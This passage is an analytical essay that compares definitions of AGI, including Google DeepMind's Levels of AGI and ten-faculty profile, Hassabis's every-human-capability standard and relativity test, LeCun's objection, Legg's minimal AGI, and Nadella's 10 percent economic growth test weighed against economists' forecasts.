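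Metacognition used to be the obvious reason for keeping language models in the lowest grade, but that reason has weakened too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goals without verbal instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate a system together with its built-in tools, which supports using the higher score if users get the same software. Either score is substantial evidence that Astra can learn in new situations, but much weaker evidence about whether it knows when to ask for help.

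### Is generality all or nothing?

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, consider Levels of AGI a valuable starting point but object to its division of systems into narrow and general. They think generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting the effects of a system needs to know the degree. A highly specialised system might cause serious problems in one industry, while a more general one could spread them across many. They propose five grades above zero:

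| Grade | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving cars |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that require different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None given |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None given |

The objection is right about the table in Levels of AGI, which would class both a program that plays only Go and a car that has to steer, plan routes and obey traffic laws as narrow. It is weaker against the paper's definition of generality, which is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. That range can be wider or narrower, so Morris and colleagues could add columns to the table without changing the definition.

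One of the five grades, G.3, covers everything from a few domains to just under half of them, so ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share it, although Claude could operate software and carry out longer plans. "Majority" is also as vague here as "most" is elsewhere, because whether a system covers a majority of domains depends on how one divides thinking into them. The grades also have no percentiles. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a three for completing tasks in several domains, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't say how well it has to complete them. Their scale would be more useful combined with the performance grades, because an assessor could then call a system competent across most domains and expert in a few.

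### The missing tasks

A more basic criticism is that Morris and colleagues never list the tasks. Without a test, nobody can calculate the percentages that make their grades look precise. The choice of tasks can also change the grade. If testers replaced the invented system's single programming task with twelve, each in a different programming language, and it scored at the 99th percentile in all of them, it would reach the expert threshold on 19 of 21 tasks, or just over 90 percent. Under the 90 percent rule, it would rise from competent to expert although its abilities had not changed.

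Morris and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't included a test, because they thought designing one was too complex for a single paper and should involve people from several organisations and disciplines. They also argued that no list of tasks could be complete, because a sufficiently general system can do more tasks than anyone could write down. They therefore wanted a "living benchmark", with a procedure for inventing and agreeing on new tasks. Testers could then look for ordinary tasks that a system couldn't do, and ignore its remaining failures for practical purposes once these were rare and peculiar enough.

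This is a good reason not to publish a permanent list, but it doesn't explain how to grade a system in the meantime. A living benchmark also makes grades harder to compare over time. If testers add difficult tasks every year, a system rated Competent in 2027 might be rated Emerging in 2029 without having got worse.

Google DeepMind has since done some of the missing work. Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, describe Levels of AGI as a first step and propose testing ten mental faculties. They want to keep the tasks private so that models can't have seen the answers in training. But they were still developing the tests in March 2026, and they found large gaps in existing tests for metacognition and learning, which Levels of AGI treats as essential. Their results also wouldn't convert directly into the grades in Levels of AGI, because they would compare systems with a broad sample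 of educated adults. A system at the 90th percentile of that sample might still be well below the 90th percentile of people with a particular skill.

### Who would set the test?

Aguilera Briones raises a different concern: the choice of tests, the certification of results and any later changes to the framework remain linked to the company that wrote it. Google DeepMind could in principle choose tasks that suited its own models, announce that one of them was competent AGI and revise the threshold if a competitor's model reached it first. Aguilera Briones doesn't accuse the company of doing this, and says explicitly that the arrangement isn't evidence of a strategic motive for placing the chatbots of 2023 in the emerging grade.

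The best available reply is the independent audit that Burnell and colleagues propose, which would make it much harder to choose easy tasks or exaggerate a score. The audit matters more when tasks are private, because outsiders can't inspect them.

An auditor could confirm that a system had passed 90 percent of the tasks, but somebody would still have to decide whether 90 percent was enough. Audits also wouldn't restrict changes to the grades. Morris and colleagues renamed the fourth grade, which made no practical difference. But if they raised the threshold for "competent" from the 50th percentile to the 60th, they could delay when a system qualifies as competent AGI, and the framework wouldn't require them to ask anyone outside the company.

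## Hassabis's standard: every cognitive capability humans have

At the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can", according to the transcript in the institute's *Fireside Chat*. The moderator had just said he raised his own standard whenever a better model came out. Hassabis replied that his had never changed in the 20 to 30 years he had worked on AI. His definition is stricter than the one in *Levels of AGI*, which allows a system to fail some tasks and still be competent AGI.

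His other recent statements are consistent with that. In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he defined AGI as matching the full range of human cognitive functions consistently, according to a summary by Summify. In September 2026 he, Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI. Their opening essay requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, as Constantin reports. (Constantin describes Hassabis as Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, though other reports that autumn still called him chief executive.)

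His forecasts have changed much more than his definition. In July 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent. At Davos in January 2026 he said that current systems were "nowhere near" it, according to Fortune (2026). A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), gives his later estimates. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, in June he expected it in three to five years, give or take a year, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years. Ignoring the margin of error, his June range ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and his October range from late 2028 to late 2029.

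These forecasts can be compared because the definition stayed the same. It is less clear why they changed. 澎湃新闻 attributes the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis runs, which announced in February that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest problems in predicting how drugs bind to proteins. That is impressive, but it is a narrow ability, so it is weak evidence about when a machine will have every human cognitive ability.

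### From one example to a definition

Hassabis gave his argument for the definition most fully in the February conversation. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is the only general intelligence we know of.
2. A system therefore has to be capable of everything the brain can do before it counts as a general intelligence.
3. Today's systems can't do some of those things.
4. So today's systems aren't AGI.

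The step from the first premise to the second is the weakest. A single example can show that a set of abilities is enough for general intelligence, but not that every one of them is necessary. Birds were once the best evidence that controlled flight was possible, but aeroplanes fly without some of the abilities birds have, such as landing on a twig.

Some people also lack one of the usual capabilities. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, although he could still pick up some physical skills. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and few people would deny that he was generally intelligent, but Hassabis's definition would exclude a machine with exactly his abilities. Today's language models partly resemble him, since they learn a great deal in training and then mostly stop learning.

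The second premise is easier to defend as a precaution. Nobody knows which of the brain's capabilities make it general, so a definition that omits any of them might omit something essential. Requiring all of them makes it unlikely that anyone will call a system AGI too early, but it also means people may recognise AGI late. Hassabis concedes that his bar is "quite high".

### What Hassabis says is missing

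The third premise can become false as AI improves, so the dates of Hassabis's statements matter. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) collects several of his 2025 statements. The table combines these with the February transcript and a statement by the DeepMind Institute's three directors, reported in *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*.

| Missing capability | January 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
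|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Yes | | | |
| Long-term planning | Yes | | Yes | |
| Long-term memory or continual learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| World models | | Yes | | |
| Invention or creativity | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | Yes | | Yes | Yes |

Continual learning means learning from experience after training has ended. At a summit in New Delhi that February, Hassabis said that developers train today's systems and then release them "kind of frozen" (Mathrubhumi, *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science*, 2026). A world model represents how an environment behaves, so that a system can predict what will happen next. Google DeepMind's world model, Genie 3, creates a playable world from a written description, but in February that world stayed coherent for only a minute.

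Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean that a system that excels at hard problems shouldn't fail at easy ones. His example of inconsistency was a model that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still get a relatively simple problem wrong if it's worded in a certain way.

A blank in the table doesn't mean that Hassabis thought the problem was solved, because he gives different examples on different occasions. The directors' statement in September mentioned only consistency and creativity. Reasoning is the only item that has plausibly dropped off because of progress, since reasoning models improved so much in 2025. Progress probably doesn't explain the absence of continual learning. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in the spring of 2026 that the ability to learn from experience and real breakthroughs were still missing, according to The Decoder.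 Vinyals added that if he had seen today's models seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI, though Hassabis, by his own account, would not have.

Creativity is the hardest item to judge. Claude Fable 5.2's results on black holes show that AI can make discoveries, but physicists had already posed those problems. In February Hassabis put more weight on what scientists call taste, which includes asking the right question and forming one's own hypothesis. He thought this was probably the hardest part of science for machines to imitate. On that view, creativity can stay on the list, but it now means something narrower than in January 2025.

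The institute's directors concede in their essay that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they "expect those gaps to be closed soon".

### The relativity test

In the July 2025 interview, Hassabis suggested two ways to check whether a system was AGI. One was to give it a broad set of cognitive tasks and let top human experts examine it. The other was to wait for what he called "lighthouse moments", such as the system inventing a new scientific conjecture or a game as good as Go.

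By February he had a more specific test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls this the Einstein Test. Hassabis thought it was clear that the systems available then would fail.

The system could build on Einstein's earlier work. By 1911 he had published special relativity and had argued that gravity bends light. The system would still have to work out that mass curves space and time, and find the equations that describe how. Testers could check its answer against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew turned about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. General relativity accounts for the difference without any adjustment.

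Running the test fairly would be difficult. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a system might fail for lack of training data. A footnote added to a later reprint could reveal the answer. The developers know the answer too, and might unintentionally favour textbooks on curved geometry when choosing the training data. And if the system produced 100,000 theories and a physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have done an important part of the work. It would be fairer to make the system choose one theory and defend it.

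It is also unclear whether the test measures the right thing, because "all the cognitive capabilities" humans can exhibit might mean what nearly everyone can do or anything that anyone has ever done. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 could have read the same papers as Einstein without discovering general relativity. If AGI requires that discovery, it presumably also requires matching the best that humans have achieved in music, law and chess, a standard no single person would meet. Many people would call a system that met it superintelligent.

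Hassabis seems to accept the more demanding reading. In the same answer, he said AGI would have to be capable of everything humans can do "with this brain architecture". Einstein's brain had broadly the same architecture as everyone else's, so on this view his discovery shows what human brains in general can do, even though few people make such discoveries.

On a more moderate reading, Einstein had a great deal of an ability that everyone has to some degree. A child who makes up a playground game is inventing something, and so is a cook who finds a substitute for a missing ingredient. A system that could invent as well as most people would have this human capability, even if it failed the relativity test.

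Hassabis called the experiment "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system", but it is a very hard test of only one capability on his list. Passing it wouldn't be enough on either reading, because a system might derive general relativity and still be unable to tell when a listener has stopped paying attention.

### Ten faculties and a profile

A month after the February conversation, Google DeepMind published a way to measure the rest of human cognition. Burnell and colleagues divide it into ten faculties. The last two, problem solving and social cognition, involve using the other eight together. The table describes all ten and gives scores for two invented systems, as the percentage of people each outperforms.

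| Faculty | What it covers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | 70 | 55 |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | 95 | 55 |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | 88 | 55 |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | 30 | 55 |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | 90 | 55 |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | 97 | 55 |
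| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | 45 | 55 |
| Executive functions | Planning, self-restraint and switching approach | 60 | 55 |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular subjects | 98 | 55 |
| Social cognition | Understanding people and responding suitably | 75 | 55 |
| Average | | 75 | 55 |

To produce such scores, testers would first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, including some that people find easy and machines find hard. They would then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults. Finally, they would work out where the system falls in the range of human scores on each faculty and publish the ten results as a profile.

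The invented systems show why a profile is better than one score for applying Hassabis's standard. System A has a much higher average, but it is worse than most people at learning and metacognition. System B is unremarkable at everything but has no such weakness. If the required level is the median person's, only system B meets the standard, because the standard demands every capability.

Burnell and colleagues don't name a profile that would count as AGI. They expect a system that scores below the median on any of the ten to struggle in at least some real situations, and a system that scores above the median on all ten to do well in many. Even a system at the 99th percentile on everything would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people includes the full range of human ability. That caution is consistent with the relativity test, since a sample of a few thousand adults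 is unlikely to include an Einstein.

Few people beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. In reality, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the figure would still be only one in eleven. System B would therefore be more evenly capable than most of the people whose scores set the standard.

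The framework covers some of the capabilities on Hassabis's list better than others. It includes planning under executive functions, but mentions continual learning only in a footnote, which says that AI systems should be able to learn and retain new knowledge over time. Burnell and colleagues left creativity out of the faculties because people disagree about how to judge whether something new is good, and because it may just be a general feature of intelligent behaviour. They would still test some of its components, such as the ability to come up with many different ideas. Hassabis could therefore reasonably say that a system lacked creativity even if it scored at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties.

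Tests could also miss inconsistency. The simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of many tasks, so a model that proves hard theorems but makes mistakes in simple sums might still get a high score for problem solving. To show this, testers would also have to publish the results for individual tasks, or at least the worst ones.

Burnell and colleagues also think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to artificial systems. Their first version leaves out the details of touch and smell, for example, because it is unclear how much these matter for intelligent behaviour. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with a definition that requires every human capability. Somebody has to decide which capabilities a machine can do without, and the definition then requires only the capabilities on an agreed list.

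Google ran a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data scientists, to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where existing tests had the largest gaps. Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes: $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each category, and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June.

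The competition awarded prizes for tests, which entrants could try out on leading models. A winning entry would therefore be a better way to measure an ability such as attention, and wouldn't settle whether any model was AGI. The competition was open for only a month, and probably few entrants could also have tested a large representative sample of people, which is what makes the scores meaningful.

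### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then about to leave Meta, rejects the premise that the brain is a general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers a podcast interview in which he said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said people play chess badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough positions to search through many possible moves. He also pointed out that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

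Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any real system has to specialise to some extent. This follows in practice from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. But he said a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He compared such a system to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and described both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines.

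That reply doesn't help his definition much. If being an approximate Turing machine were enough for general intelligence, today's foundation models would already have it, and Hassabis says they don't. An ordinary laptop with enough memory would have it too. The reply also depends on people having enough memory, which LeCun had denied.

Hassabis's better answer about chess was that it is amazing people invented it at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These achievements do suggest that the brain is unusually flexible. But the 747 took thousands of engineers and centuries of written knowledge, so the fair comparison might be with many AI systems that work together and can use a library.

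LeCun's objection also counts more against the name "AGI" than against the definition. Even if people are specialised, one can still ask whether a machine can do everything they can. Such a machine could be called "human-level AI" without changing Hassabis's standard.

LeCun has since backed a different target, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which Goldfeder and colleagues proposed in a 2026 paper. According to The Decoder, they argue that definitions such as Hassabis's and OpenAI's are either impossible to measure or internally inconsistent. They are partly right about measurement. No finite set of tests can prove that a system has every human capability, although one clear failure can prove that it doesn't. Hassabis's 2025 suggestion of inviting top experts to examine the system is still useful, because if they searched hard for a weakness and found none, that would be good evidence,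 though not proof, that the system met his standard.

### When one faculty is missing

Because Hassabis requires every capability, AI will not meet his standard until it reaches human level in the last one. Suppose AI has a 90 percent chance of reaching human level in each of the ten faculties by 2029, and that the chances are independent. It then has about a 35 percent chance of reaching human level in all ten, and about a 74 percent chance of doing so in at least nine. In practice, progress in one faculty usually comes with progress in others, which would bring the two figures closer together. Even so, requiring all ten could easily delay AGI by years.

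A system could transform the world before meeting Hassabis's definition of AGI. One that outperformed 99 percent of people at nine faculties but retained nothing it learned after training would not qualify. Its developer could still retrain it every month, and its users could give it notes to read before each task. It might do most of a country's accounting and programming, and discover new drugs.

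Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. If that is right, a substantial part of the change could come from systems that fall short of his standard. A government that waited for AGI in his sense before preparing for job losses would probably start too late. This is a reason not to rely on his definition for warning of economic change, but the definition still suits his own purpose, which is to determine when a machine has matched the human mind.

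It is also debatable whether the imagined system lacks a faculty. If good notes let it do as well on Friday as a person who had been learning all week, it might pass a test of learning, since Burnell and colleagues would count its built-in tools. But they warn that tools can change what a test measures. If a model looks up a historical date online, the test measures its ability to search the internet, not its memory. Whether Hassabis would remove continual learning from his list may therefore depend partly on whether he would count the notes.

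### Legg's "minimal AGI"

Legg also uses a lower threshold. On Google DeepMind's podcast in mid-December 2025, he said that "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028, according to The Decoder. He meant AI agents that can handle many of the cognitive tasks people do. A system that could keep accounts, plan a wedding and learn an unfamiliar card game might qualify even if it never produced an original idea in physics.

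Hassabis's forecast is now close to Legg's, even though Legg's standard is easier to meet. Two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029, and Legg gave 2028 for minimal AGI. Legg spoke ten months earlier and may have become more optimistic since. Otherwise, Hassabis must either expect faster progress than Legg did or think that the remaining capabilities will follow soon after the ordinary ones.

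Legg hasn't rejected the higher standard. He signed the September 2026 essay that requires all the capabilities of the human brain, and he told the *Financial Times* that month that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. The word "minimal" also allows for a later, fuller stage, like the grades in Levels of AGI. He and Hassabis could agree completely about what a system can do and disagree only about whether it counts as AGI yet.

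Google DeepMind's researchers don't agree on a definition either. The DeepMind Institute's website has a disclaimer that its essays shouldn't be read as Google's official view. Genewein and colleagues, also at the company, require only that a system match the median person on most cognitive tasks. A system that could do nearly all of an ordinary person's thinking but couldn't come up with a new scientific theory would be AGI for Genewein and colleagues and minimal AGI for Legg, but probably not AGI for Hassabis.

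## Nadella's test: economic growth of 10 percent

Hassabis, Legg and Genewein disagree about how much a system must be able to do to count as AGI. Nadella would look at the economy instead. In February 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what Microsoft would do with so much AI if its AI revenue rose tenfold, to $130 billion a year. Nadella answered that the first thing to look for was economic growth. According to the transcript in Patel's *Satya Nadella*, he dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and added, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

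Benchmark hacking means scoring high on a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, as a student might by memorising last year's answers. A company that writes its own definition of AGI can do something similar by choosing one that its model already meets. It has much less control over gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, because national statistical offices measure GDP.

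### Three versions of the test

Nadella gave the 10 percent figure for the world just after listing lower figures, including 5 percent for developed countries after inflation. A month later, at the annual meeting of the venture capital firm Madrona, he said AGI would have arrived when the developed world was growing at 10 percent, according to the transcript in Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision* (2025).

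An economy that grows at a rate g a year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 10 percent, that is a little over seven years.

| Version | Growth a year | Years to double | Size after ten years, if it is 1 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world (February 2025) | 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Developed countries, after inflation (February 2025) | 5% | 14.2 | 1.6 |
| Developed countries (March 2025) | 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
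| For comparison, roughly the world's recent growth | 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 |

The two February figures are hard to reconcile. Developed countries produce about 60 percent of the world's output at market exchange rates, so if they grew at 5 percent while the world grew at 10, all other countries would have to grow at 17.5 percent. Nadella was speaking off the cuff and had just said he wasn't an economist, so he probably didn't intend this combination. The February and March versions of the 10 percent test can also lead to different conclusions. If developed countries grew at 10 percent and the rest at 4 percent, the world would grow at 7.6 percent, and AGI would have arrived under the March version but not the February one.

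Nadella also made a mistake about inflation. He told Patel that developed countries were growing at about 2 percent, which would be zero after adjusting for inflation. But the usual growth figures already exclude inflation, including the 2.8 percent that GeekWire (2025) gives for American growth in 2024. Without that adjustment, the United States would have met the threshold in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, when rising prices and the recovery from the pandemic raised GDP growth in current dollars above 10 percent.

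### Where the 10 percent comes from

Nadella told the Madrona meeting that 10 percent "may have been the peak of the industrial revolution". Economic historians' estimates are far lower. Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, grew by less than 1 percent a year in the 1760s and 1770s and by about 2 percent in the early nineteenth century. Output per person grew even more slowly because the population was rising. Growth of 10 percent would be about five times Britain's early nineteenth-century rate.

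Some countries have grown at about 10 percent a year for long periods while catching up with richer ones. Japan did so in the 1960s and China for much of the three decades after 1980, largely by building factories and adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. The richest countries can't grow that way. The world economy hasn't grown by 7 percent in any year since 1960.

In a second interview with Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* (November 2025), Nadella said he hoped to compress what happened in 200 years of the Industrial Revolution into 20. This is much more ambitious than his test of 10 percent growth. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year for 200 years becomes about 52 times as large. To grow that much in 20 years, it would have to grow at 22 percent a year. At 10 percent, it would take about 42 years.

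He also argued at the Madrona meeting that investment in data centres can't pay off without broad economic growth. A company that spends $100 billion on data centres might want to earn about $100 billion a year from them, and customers will pay that much only if they gain several times as much themselves.

Nadella's argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't lead to 10 percent. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of the five largest American technology companies at $380 billion in 2025, with a forecast of roughly double that in 2026, for a total of about $1.1 trillion over two years. If customers have to gain four times as much every year, they need about $4.6 trillion, which is under 5 percent of a $100 trillion world economy. A single year of 10 percent growth would more than cover it. The necessary gain will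 keep rising as the companies continue to spend, but Nadella's arithmetic shows only that AI has to make the economy noticeably larger. He seems to have chosen 10 percent because it is a round number clearly above ordinary growth.

### A definition, or a reason to stop asking?

At Madrona, Nadella called growth his "formula for when can we say AGI has arrived". This may be a definition, but it doesn't define a kind of AI system. If the developed world's economy grew at 10 percent while businesses used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a dozen other companies, AGI would have arrived by this formula. The formula wouldn't determine which of the models was AGI, or whether any single one was.

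At the end of the February interview, Patel asked Nadella whether there would ever be a system that could do anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella objected that this work keeps changing. If an AI agent sorts his email, he can spend his time on the three drafts that need his judgment, and if AI learns to handle those too, he will have something else to do. On this view, a definition based on today's office work will be out of date by the time a system meets it. Patel replied that horses are still useful in a few places, such as terrain where cars can't go, but nobody employs millions of them any more, and asked whether the same could happen to people. Nadella didn't really answer. He said that people have valued this narrow kind of mental work for only about 200 years, which is a reason to expect human life to keep its value, but not to expect people to keep their jobs.

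By October 2025, Nadella was saying that he and Altman agreed the term AGI had become "nonsensical" because people had redefined it so often, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025). He preferred to ask whether AI was reliable in a particular field, for example whether programmers could trust an agent's code as much as they trust a compiler, the software that turns their code into a working program.

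In the November interview, Nadella described AI as a tool that amplifies people's thinking. Patel asked him what would happen if one company's model learned every job in the economy while it worked. Nadella agreed that such a model would end all competition, but argued that customers use many different models and will probably go on doing so. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from this answer that he doesn't think AGI is possible. That reads too much into the answer, in which he doubted that one company would win. In the same interview he expected companies to give computers to agents that work "fully autonomously", and said Microsoft was building its own superintelligence team.

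Nadella still emphasized growth in 2026. At a live recording of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* in June, he said that if companies boast about their models while the economy grows at 2 percent, "this is not going to end well". The summary published with the transcript, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026), still lists 10 percent growth as his benchmark for AGI. IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉：AGI并非终点，无脑烧钱撑不起AI未来* (2026) reports that he acknowledged great progress on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the result, but denied that AI would be humanity's last invention.

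In November 2026 Nadella even called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming. He meant it in a limited sense, according to a Verge report reproduced in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026). He was thinking about how an economy would be organised around AGI, and he worried that a single model could absorb every company's knowledge and leave room for only one firm. *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an essay he published in December starts from the view that AI is already capable enough for much office work. In it, Nadella advises businesses to ask how much intelligence a task is worth before they choose a model.

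The growth test is therefore best read as a replacement for the question of whether AGI exists. Nadella has become more willing to grant that AI is very capable, but he has not treated this as a sign that the test is close to being met. The two positions are consistent because his test measures economic growth rather than what models can do.

### Why growth can lag behind ability

Businesses take time to change how they work. Nadella's example is how multinational companies used to forecast sales. Offices faxed in their figures, somebody copied them into a memo, and the forecast might be ready just in time for the next quarter. Spreadsheets and email made this much faster, but only once companies stopped passing memos around and let everyone edit the same file. He expects AI to require a similar change in most office work. In November 2025 he pointed out that the Industrial Revolution produced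 visible growth only after about 70 years, and he thought AI might take 20 or 25. If he is right, a system that could do every office job in 2027 might not bring about 10 percent growth until around 2050.

Electricity followed the same pattern. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) said that factories before electrification had one large steam engine that drove all the machines through belts. Manufacturers who only replaced the steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came from redesigning the factory, giving machines their own motors and arranging the machines in the order of the work.

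Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 employees takes 100 of them off their usual work for a year to redesign how it handles claims. It settles fewer claims per employee that year, and its measured productivity falls because the statistics mostly don't count a better way of working as output. Productivity rises once the new process is running. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, applies it to AI.

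Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it can raise output. Suppose a house takes 200 hours of design and paperwork and 800 hours of work on site. If AI does all the design and paperwork instantly, and the designers move to the site, the same people can build 25 percent more houses. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 2.3 percent a year. Ten years of 10 percent growth would mean building 2.6 times as many houses. For the same people to do that, machines would have to take over about 614 of the 1,000 hours, including at least 414 on site. So a system that meets the charter's definition through office work alone could easily fail Nadella's test, however good it is at that work.

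The law can have the same effect. If every bridge design needs a licensed engineer's signature, and an engineer can responsibly check 20 designs a year, a country with 1,000 such engineers can approve at most 20,000 a year, however quickly AI draws them. Nadella considers liability one of the main limits on AI. He told Patel that nobody can deploy such systems today unless a person takes legal responsibility for them, and that no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse.

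Finally, GDP can miss some of the benefit. Say a family pays $200 a month for a maths tutor and switches to an AI tutor that is just as good for $20. The family is better off because it has $180 a month to spend on other things. If statisticians treat this as the same service at a tenth of the price, inflation-adjusted GDP goes up. If they treat the AI tutor as a new product, they miss the gain, and total spending looks the same as before. The gain would be even harder to measure if the tutor were free, or if it came from a new drug that gives retired people five more healthy years.

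### What economists expect

Economists' forecasts differ so widely that the highest growth rates are hundreds of times the lowest. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on those tasks. He assumed that AI could help with about 20 percent of work, that businesses would find it profitable to use it for 23 percent of that within ten years, and that this would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent:

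0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 = 0.0064, or about 0.6 percent over ten years.

His more precise figure is 0.66 percent. Allowing for some extra investment, he expected GDP to be about 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

Goldman Sachs was more optimistic in 2023. Its economists thought generative AI could do about a quarter of the work in the United States, and most of the people it displaced would find other productive jobs. They estimated AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years.

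Models of explosive growth start from a different assumption, that AI and robots can eventually replace people in nearly all tasks. The number of workers then stops limiting growth, because the economy can build more machines to do the work. Suppose a machine costs $50,000, does work worth $50,000 a year, and one machine in five wears out each year. The owner of 100 machines earns $5 million and spends half of it on 50 new ones. Since 20 wear out, the owner ends the year with 130, an increase of 30 percent. The machines could also do research that makes the next machines better.

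The result depends heavily on what the machines can't do. If people still have to do some essential part of the job, each extra machine adds less, just as extra designers add less when there aren't enough builders. Once a machine's work is worth only $20,000 a year, the same owner earns $2 million and spends half of it on 20 machines, which only replace those that wore out, so growth stops.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed arguments of this kind in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most probably wouldn't be decisive. They concluded that growth about ten times as fast as today's was plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

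The table compares these forecasts with Nadella's test, assuming that the economy would grow at 3 percent a year without AI.

| Forecast or standard | Economy after ten years, if it would be 1 without AI |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 1.01 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.07 |
| Nadella's test, 10 percent a year | 1.93 |
| Explosive growth, 30 percent a year | 10.3 |

To meet the test for a decade, AI would have to nearly double the size of the economy. Even Goldman Sachs's figure is less than a tenth of that gain.

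Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. They come from studies of what AI could do in about 2023, when models could answer questions but couldn't carry out a project that would take a person a week. But even much higher inputs wouldn't produce growth of 10 percent. If AI could help with half of all work, businesses used it for 80 percent of that, and it cut costs by 40 percent, his method would give a gain of 16 percent, or about 1.5 percent a year. The method leaves out new products and faster scientific progress, and it works best for small changes. The main disagreement is about whether AI will mostly make existing tasks cheaper, or will also supply an almost unlimited number of workers and researchers. Growth of 10 percent is very unlikely in the first case and quite possible in the second, provided robots can also do most physical work.

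Some forecasters expect something in between. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, predicts that AI's effects over the next decade won't be revolutionary but could help end a long period of slow growth. Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, thinks AI could raise productivity growth for a decade or more. She also warned in *Artificial Intelligence Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy* (2025) that heavy demand for capital in AI makes borrowing more expensive for everyone else, so part of the investment AI adds is offset by lower investment in other industries.

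### What AI has added so far

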